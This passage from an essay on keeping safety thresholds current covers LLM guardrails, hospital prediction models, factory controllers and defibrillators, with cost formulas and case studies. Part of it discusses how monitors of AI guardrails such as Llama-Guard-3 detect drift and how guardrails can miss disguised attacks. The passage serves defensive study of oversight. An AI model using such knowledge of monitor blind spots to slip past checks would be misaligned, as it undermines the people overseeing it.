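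Leong's test produced false alarms 5.4 times as often when the traffic was more varied than the reference sample, unless it was recalibrated on representative traffic. The monitor's alarm threshold is therefore also a fixed setting, and it can go out of date just like the threshold that the monitor checks.

To get closer to measuring accuracy, Sandoval and Topcu trained probes on a guardrail's hidden states to estimate how likely each of its decisions was to be wrong. One probe handled "safe" decisions, where an error means missing harm, and the other handled "unsafe" decisions, where an error means blocking something harmless. A rise in the number of doubtful decisions sets off an alarm, and the probe that triggered it shows whether the guardrail has become too lenient or too strict.

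They tested this on the guardrail Llama-Guard-3 by gradually mixing in one of ten categories of harm that the probes had not seen. The monitor raised an alarm in all 100 runs. It also raised 14 false alarms in 90 runs with unchanged traffic. At the typical alarm, the new category made up 11.5% of the traffic, and about 400 of its items had already arrived. Few services would ever see one kind of attack reach such a share. A plain Kolmogorov–Smirnov test on the scores also caught all 100 changes, slightly later and without any false alarms, so it is not obvious that the probes are worth the trouble for detection alone. (They have a second use, which is to correct individual decisions.)

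Sandoval and Topcu simulated all the changes, and their method requires access to the guardrail's internals, which customers of an online service usually don't have. The monitor also raised no alarm in two later tests. By then, the researchers had accepted several earlier attack categories as part of normal traffic, and the new one no longer stood out. In their design, staff label cases only after an alarm, so they couldn't tell whether the lack of one was harmless. Even after an alarm, a sample of 300 labelled cases measured the catch rate with a standard error of 3 to 7 percentage points. Such a sample would probably reveal a fall from 75% to 57%, but could easily miss a fall of five points.

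### Planted test cases

If harmful cases are rare, staff can write harmful messages themselves, send them through the live service and count how many the guardrail catches. Testing forty planted messages takes an afternoon, instead of ten months of waiting for real ones. The operator needs a way to stop a missed test case from doing damage. Unlike a replay through the software alone, planted cases can also test the people who approve an agent's actions, as the Claude Code experiment showed.

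One planted case is enough to test a setting that should respond every time. A fictitious two-year-old with no lead test, checked every morning, would have exposed the faulty lead reminder on the first day of the fault. The demonstration that exposed the faulty thyroid reminder was an accidental test of this kind.

Planted cases test only for problems that somebody has thought of. The Gemini probe was much worse at catching disguised attacks than short ones, so an operator who planted only short ones would overestimate how well it catches attacks. Attackers also change their methods, so last year's test messages may measure protection against attacks no longer in use.

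Machines in the physical world sometimes allow a different check, because they may later detect something they missed at first. In *Meets Expectations* (2026), Borth, Tiemann and Barbini propose such a check for self-driving cars. Nobody knows how many pedestrians a car's camera has overlooked, but when it detects one at 10 metres, the car's software can check whether it had also detected that pedestrian at 20 metres, as it should have. The result has to be compared with what is expected in the current weather, since a sunny spell can hide the effect of a scratched lens. The check can't reveal pedestrians the camera never detected.

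### Indicators tied to assumptions

The delivery van's shield assumes a braking rate of 6 m/s². The van could test this assumption directly by measuring its real braking rate at every hard stop, and a run of values near 5 would reveal the problem before any collision.

Engineers in some industries write such assumptions into a safety case, a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a particular use. In *Reconciling Safety Measurement and Dynamic Assurance*, Denney and Pai (2024) attach indicators to the safety case. Each indicator has a metric, a threshold and an exposure, which is the period or number of events over which staff measure the metric. Their example is an aircraft that taxis by itself, using a neural network to estimate its position from camera images. One safeguard disengages the network if the aircraft strays too far from the centreline. The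 indicator for this safeguard allows at most two failures to disengage in ten taxi operations.

The example uses made-up numbers. The safeguard worked in 24 of 32 tests before deployment, or 75%. Later, to save time on the runway, the operator lets the aircraft stray farther before the network disengages. Staff keep counting failures by the original definition, which Denney and Pai consider essential, and find four in ten operations. Adding these to the test results gives a new estimate:

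(24 + 6) / (32 + 10) = 71%

The four failures also imply that the runway markings are obscured more often than the engineers had assumed. With both changes, the estimated risk of running off the side of the runway rises from 1.6 to 2.4 per 100,000 operations. If the operator also relaxes the emergency braking, the risk rises to 24 per 100,000 and breaches the approved target. Even at that risk, the operator would have a 79% chance of completing 1,000 operations without running off the side, so an operator who counted only accidents would probably think everything was fine.

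Denney and Pai call this practical drift, meaning that everyday compromises gradually use up a system's safety margin. In their example somebody relaxes the safeguards, whereas a stale setting stays the same, but the indicators would show a change in either case. However, the limit of two failures in ten operations is a poor one, because a safeguard that still worked 75% of the time, as it did in the tests, would exceed it in 47% of all sets of ten operations. Indicators based on rare events need a long period of operation, for the same reason that measuring a catch rate requires many harmful messages.

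Choosing useful metrics is harder than collecting them. *A Systems Approach to Risk Management Through Leading Safety Indicators* (Leveson, 2015) reports that NASA was collecting 600 metrics a month on the Space Shuttle just before it lost *Columbia*, and that none of them helped to predict the loss. Leveson, an engineer at MIT, proposes identifying the assumptions that a system's safety depends on and looking for signs that one of them has weakened. Leveson calls foreseeable changes, such as new construction near a plant, signposts, and engineers can plan responses to them in advance. To catch unplanned changes, staff have to keep checking during operation whether each assumption still holds.

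Growth in Waymo's fleet could have signaled that its confirmation rule needed review. The Patriot needed a different kind of check, such as a log of running hours to test the Army's assumption that runs were short.

Leveson would list any assumption that could plausibly fail during the system's lifetime, without estimating how likely that is, because accident investigators often find that somebody had identified the hazard and dismissed it as too unlikely. This makes the list long, and Leveson accepts that operators then need a way to decide what to check and how often. The proposal is based on past accidents, where the broken assumption is much easier to identify than it would have been beforehand.

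Union Carbide's plant in Bhopal, India, the site of the 1984 gas leak, stored a toxic chemical that had to stay cold. When the plant turned off the refrigeration unit, most likely to save money, it also raised the threshold of the high-temperature alarm. The new threshold matched the warmer storage conditions, but it removed the early warning. A record of the assumptions behind the original threshold would have shown that it depended on working refrigeration, and so that the refrigeration needed attention. But a record helps only if somebody acts on it. Two years before the leak, an audit had found many of the plant's safety devices, including alarms, inoperable or inadequate, and Union Carbide did not make sure that anyone fixed them.

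## What it costs to keep settings current

An operator who finds a stale setting still has to retune it. Shire and Kim's reset with 1,000 stored prompts took about as little work as a retuning can, because the prompts already had labels and no customers depended on the result. Retuning a live system takes more work.

### The steps of one retuning

The table lists the steps for the customer-service guardrail, with illustrative hours for each. They total 80 hours, which would cost $8,000 at $100 an hour.

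| Step | Who usually does it | Hours | What adds to the work |
|---|---|---|---|
| Collect recent cases | Data engineers | 8 | More sites and data sources |
| Label them | People who know the subject | 20 | More sites and kinds of user |
| Choose the value | An analyst or a program | 2 | More settings |
| Test it with everything that depends on it | Engineers and the staff who act on the alerts | 20 | More connected systems |
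| Get approval | Whoever answers for the risk | 8 | More settings |
| Roll it out | IT staff or the vendor | 6 | More sites and software versions |
| Watch it | Operations staff | 16 | More sites |

Sculley and colleagues recommended having a program choose the value, which takes seconds once the cases are labelled but saves only two of the 80 hours. Labelling takes 20 hours because staff need about a minute for each of 1,200 messages. Most employees can recognise an abusive message, but recognising a disguised attack needs a security specialist, and telling a dangerous heart rhythm from a harmless one needs a clinician.

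Testing requires someone who knows what else uses the score. A second rule may send an alert at a lower threshold, or a team may have planned its shifts around the current number of flags. Few people in an organisation know all of these connections, and those who do tend to be busy. *Considerations for Quality Control Monitoring of Machine Learning Models in Clinical Practice* advises hospital teams to decide early who will check a model, how often, and who can leave other projects if it needs retraining.

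Each site with different customers needs its own cases, labels and tests, so keeping settings current at ten such sites costs nearly ten times as much as at one. The cost per machine is much lower for a thousand identical robots in similar warehouses, because they can all use the same tested value.

### Hundreds of control loops per engineer

Factories have decades of experience keeping settings current. In a control loop, a controller reads a measurement such as temperature and adjusts a valve to keep that measurement near a target. Almost all of these controllers use PID (proportional-integral-derivative) control, with a few tuning numbers that determine how strongly they react. Most tuning numbers aren't safety settings, although the same controllers usually have alarm limits too. Tuning numbers go out of date in a similar way to safety settings, as equipment wears and the plant switches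 to other products.

Around 2000, Desborough and Miller, in *Increasing Customer Value of Industrial Control Performance Monitoring*, reported how 26,000 PID controllers at Honeywell's customers and other plants were performing:

| Performance | Share of controllers |
|---|---|
| Excellent or acceptable | 32% |
| Fair or poor | 32% |
| Not controlling (in manual mode or stuck at a limit for over 30% of the data) | 36% |

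Some controllers in the last group were supposed to be off, such as those that plants use only during startup. Honeywell also had a commercial interest in the result, because it was developing software to monitor controllers. But the figures resemble an earlier estimate. According to ISA, a professional society for automation engineers, the president of Techmation claimed in a 1993 article that over 30% of controllers ran in manual mode and 65% were badly tuned, or deliberately detuned to hide other faults.

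The workload helps explain this. Desborough and Miller report that the median control engineer was responsible for 289 PID loops, and the busiest tenth for 576 or more. Spending one day a year on each of 289 loops would take more working days than a year has. These engineers also looked after alarm systems and more advanced controllers, and many plants had no dedicated control engineer.

Desborough and Miller found few economies of scale in tuning. A hard disk maker can copy one set of tuning numbers into thousands of identical units. But two paper machines with the same design still differ in their raw materials and products, so an engineer has to tune each one separately. A guardrail that a vendor sells to fifty companies is probably more like the paper machines, since each company has its own traffic.

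Better information about each loop would help, but it is expensive. A mathematical model of how one process responds to its controller cost $250 to $1,000 in engineering time, not counting software, training or disruption from testing. Modeling every loop in a relatively small plant, with 500 loops, would therefore cost $125,000 to $500,000. Plants had such models for far less than 1% of their controlled processes.

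Monitoring is cheaper. In an older article, ABB, which sells monitoring systems, put the extra cost at €100 to €200 per loop, compared with the €5,000 to €100,000 that a chemical company invests in the loop itself. But monitoring only identifies the loops that need attention, and somebody still has to find out why. Honeywell interviewed its customers and found that new tuning numbers solved only a small proportion of the problems, because the cause was often elsewhere in the process.

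A careful diagnosis can also save work. When temperatures in a reactor at a BP refinery in Scotland began to swing, the staff wanted to avoid the cost and delay of redesigning the whole control system. An outside specialist found four badly tuned controllers, updated a small fraction of the process models and changed some temperature limits. Throughput then rose. The refinery avoided a full redesign, but it needed an expert who knew both the chemistry and the control software.

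### Staff and coverage in hospitals

Hospitals now face a similar problem with predictive models, such as those that estimate how likely a patient is to deteriorate. Stanford needed 115 staff hours to audit two models for fairness and reliability, according to KFF Health News' *Health Care AI, Intended To Save Money* (January 2025). That is less than three weeks of work for one person, but the audit took eight to ten months, presumably in large part because staff were waiting for data and for people with other duties. The 115 hours don't include fixing any problems the audit found.

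*Generative AI adoption is more widespread than predictive AI at US hospitals* (Richwine, Everson and Nong, 2026) found that hospitals with any AI used it for an average of 9.4 of 16 listed purposes. If each purpose involved one model and each model took as long to audit as Stanford's, a yearly audit would take about 540 hours, or more than a quarter of a full-time job. Many hospitals have several models for one purpose, so this is probably an underestimate.

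KFF Health News describes a tool at the University of Pennsylvania's health system that estimates a cancer patient's chance of dying and reminds doctors to discuss the patient's wishes. A routine check found that the tool had become 7 percentage points worse at its predictions during the COVID-19 pandemic. It had failed hundreds of times to prompt a conversation. The oncologist who led the study said that many institutions do not routinely monitor their tools.

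The national figures are more encouraging, but they measure an easier task. In *Health Affairs*, Nong and colleagues analysed a 2023 survey of 2,425 US hospitals. About 65% used predictive models, according to the University of Minnesota. MedTech Dive reported that 61% of those hospitals had checked the models for accuracy on their own data and 44% had checked for bias. Fierce Healthcare's *Not enough hospitals are testing their predictive AI models for accuracy, bias* reports that local checks were more common at hospitals that had higher profit margins, belonged to a health system, or had built their own models.

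Chang, Owusu-Mensah and colleagues (2025), in *Hospital Trends in the Use, Evaluation, and Governance of Predictive AI, 2023-2024*, give newer figures from the same survey. They cover only hospitals that use predictive AI:

| What hospitals checked | All or most models, 2023 | All or most models, 2024 | At least some models, 2024 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | 63% | 71% | 82% |
| Bias | 44% | 57% | 74% |
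| Performance after launch | Not asked | 58% | 79% |

Another 18% answered "don't know" about checks after launch, even though the survey went to the person who knew most about the hospital's IT. About half of the hospitals replied in 2024. The answers are self-reported, and a hospital that looked at a model once counts the same as one that tests it every week.

Interviews suggest that many of the checks are light. *Managing a “responsibility vacuum” in AI monitoring and governance in healthcare* (Owens, Griffen and Damaraju, 2025) reports interviews with 21 experts about how hospitals look after their models. None described a well-resourced, structured maintenance plan. One informatics chief had started by asking staff to check each model once a year, because five years earlier they had checked nothing. Another specialist's team tracks whether predictions drift outside set limits. When they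 do, the team has to work out whether retraining the model and changing its thresholds is enough or whether it needs a better model.

### How often to retune

Retuning a setting uses resources, but leaving it stale does harm, so the best retuning interval lies somewhere between daily and never. A simple formula gives the interval that minimizes the combined loss.

Suppose one retuning costs C and makes the setting right again. From then on, the expected monthly loss from the setting grows by k each month, so after t months it is kt. Over an interval of T months, the loss adds up to kT²/2, an average of kT/2 a month. The cost of the retuning, spread over the same interval, is C/T a month. Together:

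average monthly cost = C/T + kT/2

A longer interval makes the first term smaller and the second larger. The total is lowest where its slope, −C/T² + k/2, is zero:

T = √(2C/k)

At this interval, the operator spends as much on retuning as it loses to the ageing setting. With the illustrative cost of $8,000 and a loss that grows by $500 each month, the best interval is √32, or about 5.7 months:

| Months between retunings | Retuning, per month | Loss, per month | Total, per month |
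|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | $8,000 | $250 | $8,250 |
| 3 | $2,667 | $750 | $3,417 |
| 5.7 | $1,414 | $1,414 | $2,828 |
| 12 | $667 | $3,000 | $3,667 |
| 24 | $333 | $6,000 | $6,333 |

The operator doesn't need to know k precisely. Because of the square root, an estimate four times too high halves the interval, which raises the total by only 25%. An estimate four times too low doubles the interval and raises the total by the same amount. Either waiting two years or retuning every month brings the total to more than twice the minimum.

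An operator can estimate k for false alarms from the time staff spend dismissing them. *Impact of Artificial Intelligence-Enhanced Insertable Cardiac Monitors on Device Clinic Workflow* estimated that time for clinics that each follow 600 patients with implanted heart monitors. Ordinary monitors sent 5,078 needless alerts a year, which took a projected 956 staff hours and cost $50,399. Monitors with an AI filter sent 2,110, which took 397 hours and cost $20,929. In both cases, a needless alert took about 11 minutes and cost about $10. At that price, a k of $500 means 50 more false alarms each month than in the month before.

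### Where the formula goes wrong

The formula assumes that a setting gets worse gradually, but a software update or a power cut can make it wrong in a day. If an update causes a loss of $3,000 a month and arrives at a random point in the 5.7-month interval, the operator loses about $8,500 on average before the next scheduled retuning, which is more than it would cost to retune straight away.

Rare disasters are a harder problem. Suppose a stale setting can cause an accident costing $10 million, and each month since the last retuning adds 1 in 20,000 to the monthly chance of that accident. The expected loss then grows by $500 a month, as in the example, and the formula again gives a retuning interval of 5.7 months. But an operator that retuned only every 24 months would still have about a 93% chance of going ten years without an accident, in which case it would see little sign in its own records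 that k was above zero. The formula also treats one loss of $10 million as no worse than a million false alarms at $10 each, although the accident could kill somebody or bankrupt the operator. The people harmed may also not be the ones who saved money on retuning.

Retuning can also introduce new errors. At the Boston hospital, somebody editing the lead-test reminder accidentally switched it off, and it stayed off for 850 days. Desborough and Miller give the example of a night-shift operator who adjusts a controller so that the plant can run at full output. The next day's shift wants to save energy and doesn't know about the change. The controller sets off one alarm after another until the day operator switches it to manual, which wastes some of the energy the shift was trying to save.

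An operator can account for this risk by adding its expected cost to the price of a retuning. If one retuning in 20 introduces an error that costs $40,000, the average retuning costs $2,000 more, so C rises to $10,000 and the best interval lengthens from 5.7 to 6.3 months. It may be better to spend more on testing and monitoring. *Hidden labor, monitoring, and exit burdens after hospital operational AI deployment* (Wang and Wang, 2026) reports that at UW Health in Wisconsin, which uses AI to draft clinical notes, the accuracy of the diagnosis codes in the notes fell from 79% to 35% after a change to a template. Staff found the drop because they reviewed the tool every week, and they redesigned the template and trained its users.

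### Research on when retraining pays

Machine learning researchers have studied a closely related decision, which is when to retrain a whole model on newer data. Retraining usually costs more than moving a threshold, but it involves the same trade-off. Regol, Schwinn and colleagues (2025), in *When to retrain a machine learning model*, add up the cost of retraining and the cost of the model's mistakes, and look for the schedule with the lowest total. They express the price of retraining as a ratio, α:

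α = cost of one retraining / (cost of one mistake × number of predictions per period)

An α of 0.9 means that retraining once is as bad as getting 90% of one period's predictions wrong. In one test, a model predicted whether electricity prices in New South Wales would rise or fall. The table compares the best possible retraining schedule, which can be worked out only afterwards, with two methods that had to decide as they went along. One is a drift detector that retrains whenever the data change noticeably. The other, the researchers' own, forecasts how accurate the old and new models will be.

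| | Retrainings when costly (α = 0.9) | Total cost | Retrainings when cheap (α = 0.1) | Total cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Best possible schedule | 0 | 2.68 | 5.6 | 1.93 |
| Forecasting method | 0.1 | 2.69 | 2.5 | 2.24 |
| Drift detector | 1.0 | 3.27 | 1.0 | 2.47 |

When retraining was cheap, the best schedule retrained the model an average of 5.6 times and raised average accuracy from about 66% to 83%. When retraining was expensive, the same number of retrainings would have cost 5.04, almost twice as much as all the mistakes of a model that was never retrained. The drift detector retrained equally often in both cases because it doesn't factor in the cost. An alarm that the data have changed is therefore a reason to review a setting, but it isn't enough to show that changing the setting is worth the cost.

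Regol and colleagues also prove an upper limit on how many retrainings can be worthwhile over T periods:

number of retrainings ≤ T − √(α/L)

Here L is the most that training on one further period of data can change the error rate. The ratio α/L corresponds to C/k in the interval formula. If C is $8,000 and k is $500, the square root of the ratio is 4, so the limit over 24 months is 20 retunings. The interval formula gives about four, so the limit is loose. It is more useful for ruling out retuning. In this example, an operator who plans to replace the system in less than five months shouldn't retune it.

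The forecasting method had the lowest total cost on six of the seven datasets, though sometimes by very little. It needs an estimate of α, which Regol and colleagues acknowledge can be very hard to make, but it still worked well in tests with a wrong α. However, the experiments weighted every mistake equally, whereas a missed attack usually does far more harm than a false alarm.

Zanotti (2025), in *On the retraining frequency of global forecasting models*, tested ten kinds of retail sales forecasting model on daily data from Walmart and weekly data from online sellers. Retraining every month instead of every week often cut computing time by about 75%. Forecast accuracy hardly changed, and for most models it fell by less than 5% even after a year without retraining.

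Zanotti's models also estimated how uncertain each forecast was, and those estimates went out of date sooner. For the Walmart data, the best update interval was three to four weeks for the forecasts but around two weeks for the uncertainty estimates. Safety thresholds usually depend on the rare, extreme cases that the uncertainty estimates describe, so a model's average accuracy may be a poor guide to when its threshold needs updating.

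Infrequent retraining suits shops with stable demand, and Zanotti warns that the result may not hold where trends shift. The savings also cover only computing. Zanotti estimates that a retailer the size of Walmart would spend about $750,000 on weekly retraining with daily data, and about $250,000 if it trained only once. In the guardrail example, by contrast, nearly all of the $8,000 pays for people, so cheaper computing would barely reduce it.

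### Costs that nobody has measured

Figures for that human work are scarce. Wang and Wang cite a review of 117 economic evaluations of AI, of which only 28% reported the cost of introducing the system and 57% the cost of running it. They found a few studies that measured the time a tool saved, but hardly any that measured the work it created. For example, three hospitals in Taiwan estimated that an AI tool for nurses' handover notes saved 474 to 981 hours a month and reported operating costs of $1,871 to $2,464 a month, but did not measure the cost of monitoring the tool. At another hospital system, researchers counted 1,804 corrections clinicians made to AI-written notes, but did not measure how long the corrections took.

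Where figures for upkeep exist, they often include other work. *Paying for clinical AI* describes a health system where ten people supported a note-writing tool for more than 2,400 clinicians. Their work included installing the tool, training users and solving everyday problems, and the figure doesn't separate out any time spent keeping settings current. Other figures are assumptions. *Cost-Benefit Analysis of Preventing Acute Care Use in Oncology Patients* includes yearly maintenance and a quarter of a nurse's time to handle alerts, for a system no hospital had yet put into use.

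Nobody appears to have published how many staff hours it takes to retune language-model guardrails or the permission lists of AI agents. The loss from leaving a setting alone is even less well known, because an operator would have to find the cases that the old setting missed and estimate the loss from each. Researchers at the University of Pennsylvania did find hundreds of missed prompts, but KFF Health News gives no estimate of the resulting losses to the patients or the hospital.

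## Why operators put the work off

### When somebody else bears the loss

The interval formula gives a retuning interval of about six months for the customer-service guardrail. It assumes that the operator who pays for the retuning bears the whole loss from the ageing setting, but operators often bear only part of it. When Waymo's cars blocked streets during the San Francisco power cut, for example, ambulance crews and dispatchers waiting on hold bore some of the loss.

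Suppose the operator bears a share s of the loss. The loss it sees then grows by s × k each month instead of k, and its cheapest interval becomes:

T = √(2C / (s × k))

An operator that bears a fifth of the loss retunes √5 times less often, or about 2.2 times. With the earlier illustrative figures ($8,000 per retuning and a loss that grows by $500 a month), the result is:

| Share of the loss the operator bears | Its cheapest interval | Total monthly cost to everyone |
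|---|---|---|
| All | 5.7 months | $2,828 |
| Half | 8.0 months | $3,000 |
| A fifth | 12.6 months | $3,795 |
| A twentieth | 25.3 months | $6,641 |

It does little damage if the operator bears only half the loss, but an operator that bears only a fifth has a real reason to wait. Retuning every 5.7 months instead of every 12.6 would then raise its own costs by about $430 a month and reduce other people's losses by about $1,400 a month.

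The operator's share of the harm can also depend on the kind of error. False alarms waste its staff's time, but customers whose data is stolen bear much of the harm from a missed attack. An operator that considers only its own losses will therefore fix a guardrail that fails closed sooner than one that fails open.

*Challenges to the Monitoring of Deployed AI Systems* (Rao, Keller and colleagues, 2026), a report from the US standards agency NIST, quotes a practitioner who saw too few incentives for AI makers and deployers "to worry about harms to human stakeholders". But lawsuits, recalls and lost permits can shift losses from such harms back to the operator, sometimes years later. Weak incentives to protect others also can't explain why operators neglect settings when they bear the whole loss themselves. The badly tuned controllers that Desborough and Miller counted mostly wasted the plants'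 own money.

### The capability trap

Repenning and Sterman (2001) offer an explanation for that kind of neglect in *Nobody Ever Gets Credit for Fixing Problems That Never Happened*. They had studied companies' improvement programmes for a decade, with more than a dozen detailed cases in industries from oil to telecommunications. In their model, output depends on the hours people work and on their capability, meaning how much each hour produces. Capability declines unless people spend time maintaining it.

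When output falls short of its target, managers can ask for more work or for more upkeep. More work helps at once, while upkeep helps only after a delay. People who are already working as many hours as they can make time for the extra work by skipping upkeep. Output rises, and for a while nothing goes wrong. Then capability declines, output falls short again, and there is even less time for upkeep. Repenning and Sterman call this the capability trap.

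A hypothetical example illustrates the timing. A team has 100 hours a week, spends 20 on upkeep and produces one unit in each of the other 80. It then stops all upkeep, and its output per hour starts to fall by 5% a month.

| Time since upkeep stopped | Hours of production | Units per hour | Units per week |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before | 80 | 1.00 | 80 |
| First week | 100 | 1.00 | 100 |
| 4 months | 100 | 0.81 | 81 |
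| 5 months | 100 | 0.77 | 77 |
| 12 months | 100 | 0.54 | 54 |
| 12 months, upkeep resumed | 80 | 0.54 | 43 |

For four months after a team stops doing upkeep, it looks better than it did before. After a year it is doing badly, but resuming upkeep would cut its output by another fifth before anything improved. A manager who judged the return to upkeep by its first month would probably cancel it.

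Managers also tend to learn the wrong lesson from the early months. Repenning and Sterman describe a shortfall of six hours of work per person each week. Under pressure, people find two hours by taking fewer breaks and four by cutting upkeep and training. The manager sees six extra hours of output, can't see where they came from, and concludes that the staff had been slacking. The companies then promoted the people who rescued troubled projects, so more and more of their senior managers had succeeded that way.

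An internal comparison in 1991 found that the chemical company Du Pont spent 10% to 30% more on maintenance than the industry leaders, relative to the value of its plants, yet its plants ran 10% to 15% less of the time. A team built a simulation game that let staff play through several years of plant maintenance in a few hours. Direct maintenance costs fell by an average of 20% at plants that adopted the programme by the end of 1993, but rose by 7% at 23 comparable plants that did not.

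A BP refinery in Lima, Ohio, used the same game. Its maintenance costs rose by 30% in the first six months, as the model predicts, but pumps eventually ran for 58 months between failures instead of 12. One team stopped the refinery from burning off butane gas. The fix took two weeks, cost $5,000 and saved $1.5 million a year. Team members had known about the problem and its solution for eight years.

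These cases make the trap believable, but they don't show how common it is. Nobody assigned plants to the programme at random, and the plants that took it up may have had better managers. The staff at Lima were also working under a threat of closure, which is a strong motive in itself. *The Capability Trap*, a later conference paper, applies the idea to American health care and to a fatal bridge collapse in Minneapolis. Because the theory can be fitted to so many failures after they happen, it needs a test that could prove it wrong.

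Teams are most easily trapped into postponing the retuning of a safety setting when it fails closed, because the people who could retune it may be the same people who handle its false alarms. Heart-monitor clinics needed 11 minutes for each needless alert. At that rate, about 440 false alarms take as much time as the 80-hour retuning. A busy team can easily lose that much time every month and conclude that it has none left to fix the setting.

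A setting that fails open creates no such queue, because the attacks it misses give the team no extra work. The pleasant period that the table shows in the first months can therefore last for years.

### Blame for changing a setting

Suppose an outdated threshold carries a 3% chance of a serious accident each year, and a new one would carry a 1% chance. If an accident follows the change, the change can be traced through the log to the engineer who made it. If an accident happens under the old threshold, there is no recent change to blame on anyone. An engineer who expects blame only for things they changed therefore faces a 1% chance of being blamed for an accident each year after retuning, and no chance after leaving the threshold alone. That gives the engineer a reason to put off retuning, even though it would make an accident less likely.

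People with no career at stake have shown a similar preference in experiments. In a 1990 study, the psychologists Ilana Ritov and Jonathan Baron asked people to imagine a child who might die of a disease, or of the vaccine against it. Many were reluctant to vaccinate even when the vaccine was much less likely to kill the child than the disease was. Psychologists call this omission bias, the tendency to judge harm from an action more severely than equal or greater harm from inaction.

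Status quo bias is a preference for whatever is already in place. The economists William Samuelson and Richard Zeckhauser reported in 1988 that people chose an option more often when a questionnaire described it as the current arrangement. They found the same pattern in real health insurance decisions at a university, where long-serving employees stayed with older plans that new employees were less likely to pick.

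An engineering team differs from both groups. Employees who choose a health plan don't have to justify their choice to anyone, but an engineer may have to defend a new threshold to a manager, a customer or a court, which could make the bias stronger. An organisation can also weaken the bias by making one named person responsible for keeping a threshold right, because that person can then be blamed for leaving it alone. Investigators also blame inaction when there was a warning, as with the audit at Bhopal. The experiments make the bias plausible in organisations but don't measure how large it is there.

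Repenning and Sterman report that engineers in all the organisations they studied routinely hid serious design problems because they feared punishment. At one, the engineers' motto was "never reveal you have a problem until you also have the solution". Another group called its weekly progress meeting the "liars' club", because each person hoped that a colleague's defect would come out first. Anyone who proposes retuning a setting has to start by saying that the current value is wrong. In a company like those, that alone may be enough to stop the proposal, although hiding a defect isn't the same as refusing to change a setting.

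### Values without a recorded reason

An operator who finds a threshold of 82 in a configuration file can't tell from the number why it was chosen. It may have been set to give a 1% false-positive rate, or to keep the number of flags within what two reviewers could handle in 2024. In the first case, the operator should retune it when the scores change. In the second, the operator could lower it once a third reviewer joins. If the person who chose it has left and wrote nothing down, their successor has to investigate to change it safely, and may prefer to leave it alone.

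If finding the reason for a setting's value adds 40 hours to the 80-hour retuning, the cost rises from $8,000 to $12,000, but the best interval between retunings rises only from 5.7 to 6.9 months. That cost is therefore a poor explanation for why operators leave a value they can't explain unchanged for years. It seems more likely that they are afraid of breaking something they don't know about and being blamed for it.

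Operators leave the reasons for a setting unrecorded partly because of the capability trap. Repenning and Sterman describe a company that wanted a shared library of designs and simulation results. An engineer who skipped the documentation finished her own project sooner, but her colleagues could not reuse her work later. Writing down why a threshold is 82 likewise takes time now and mostly helps someone the operator doesn't know.

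It is hard to say how often a missing reason delays retuning. Sculley and colleagues criticized thresholds stored as numbers with no explanation, but did not count how often this stopped someone from changing one. There is also evidence that knowing the reason isn't enough. With implanted defibrillators, doctors knew why the old values had been popular and could read in a leading journal why they should change, but most of the old values stayed in place.

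### Defibrillators that kept their old settings

An implantable cardioverter-defibrillator (ICD) is a device in the chest that monitors the heartbeat for dangerously fast rhythms and treats them with a burst of rapid pacing or an electric shock. The two settings that matter most here are the heart rate above which the device reacts and how long the fast rhythm must last before it does. If the device treats a rhythm that isn't one of the dangerous ones, doctors call this inappropriate therapy. A shock can be very painful for a conscious patient.

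For years, doctors chose low rates and short delays. According to Martini, Kalscheur and colleagues (2022), in *Outcomes Following Standardized Implantable Cardioverter-defibrillator Reprogramming*, they thought that only rapid treatment would prevent sudden death. A trial called MADIT-RIT, published in November 2012, compared that approach with two more patient ones:

| Programming | What the device treated (beats per minute) |
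|---|---|
| Conventional | 170 to 199 after 2.5 seconds, 200 or more after 1 second |
| High-rate | Only rhythms of about 200 or more |
| Delayed | 170 to 199 after 60 seconds, 200 to 249 after 12 seconds, 250 or more after 2.5 seconds |

Both new kinds of programming cut the risk of a first inappropriate therapy by more than three-quarters. About half as many patients died in the high-rate group as in the conventional group. Many slower arrhythmias apparently stop by themselves, so a device that waits can avoid treating them.

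Doctors had some reason to be cautious about the fall in deaths. The American College of Cardiology's *Multicenter Automatic Defibrillator Implantation Trial–Reduce Inappropriate Therapy* (2012) called the findings "hypothesis generating" and in need of further study. A later analysis by Ruwald, Schuger and colleagues, *Mortality Reduction In Relation To ICD Programming In MADIT-RIT*, noted that the cause of the fall had not yet been fully evaluated. The evidence for a fall in needless treatments was stronger, and other trials soon supported it. In November 2015, four international heart-rhythm societies recommended a treatment threshold of at least 185 beats per minute, a delay of at least 6 seconds before treatment, or both.

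(Strictly, the old values weren't stale. They had been poor from the start, and the trial revealed it. A clinic that had to decide whether to replace them still faced the same choice as an operator with a stale setting.)

#### What doctors changed

Varma, Jones and colleagues (2019), in *How Well Do Results From Randomized Clinical Trials and/or Recommendations*, followed what happened next using the remote-monitoring records of 232,982 American patients who received devices from one manufacturer, Boston Scientific, between 2008 and 2017. The company had also funded the trial, and three of the paper's five researchers worked for it.

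| Group of devices | Share with one of the trial's new settings |
|---|---|
| Implanted before the trial was published | 0.5% |
| Implanted afterwards | 13.6% |
| Implanted before, reprogrammed in person afterwards | 2.0% |

The last row covers 58,739 devices, or 64% of the 91,171 older implants that were still sending data after publication. Clinic staff had connected to each of these devices and changed at least one setting. Only 1,165 of them had the trial's settings afterwards, and 1.3% of the group had already had them. After the 2015 recommendations, clinics reprogrammed another 44,901 older devices and gave the recommended settings to 8.5% of them.

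These percentages overstate how much doctors resisted the trial's message. A doctor who accepted it but chose 190 beats per minute instead of 200 would be counted in the table as ignoring it. By the looser standard of the 2015 recommendations, the share of new implants with suitable settings rose from 40% in 2012 to 57% in 2013 and 71% in 2015. It was 73% the year after the recommendations came out, so they added very little. Nearly half of the devices implanted before the recommendations already met them, so many of the devices outside the 8.5% may have needed no change.

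Some patients also had good reasons to keep a lower threshold. Martini and colleagues excluded anyone whose device had already treated a genuine arrhythmia, but the national figures include such patients. In *Impact of Statement-Concordant Implantable Cardioverter-Defibrillator Programming on Therapy Reduction* (2025), Koya, Temma and colleagues described in passing the recommended settings as widely adopted in Western practice. Part of that wider adoption may have come from doctors replacing old devices with new ones.

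#### Which explanation fits

These patients were already at the clinic with their devices connected, so lack of time for an appointment can't explain the 2%. Changing the settings is also quick. *Cloud Follow-Up in Patients With Cardiovascular Implantable Electronic Devices* reports that remote sessions for 325 devices in China, mostly pacemakers, took an average of 5.4 minutes, including the check, any reprogramming and a short conversation.

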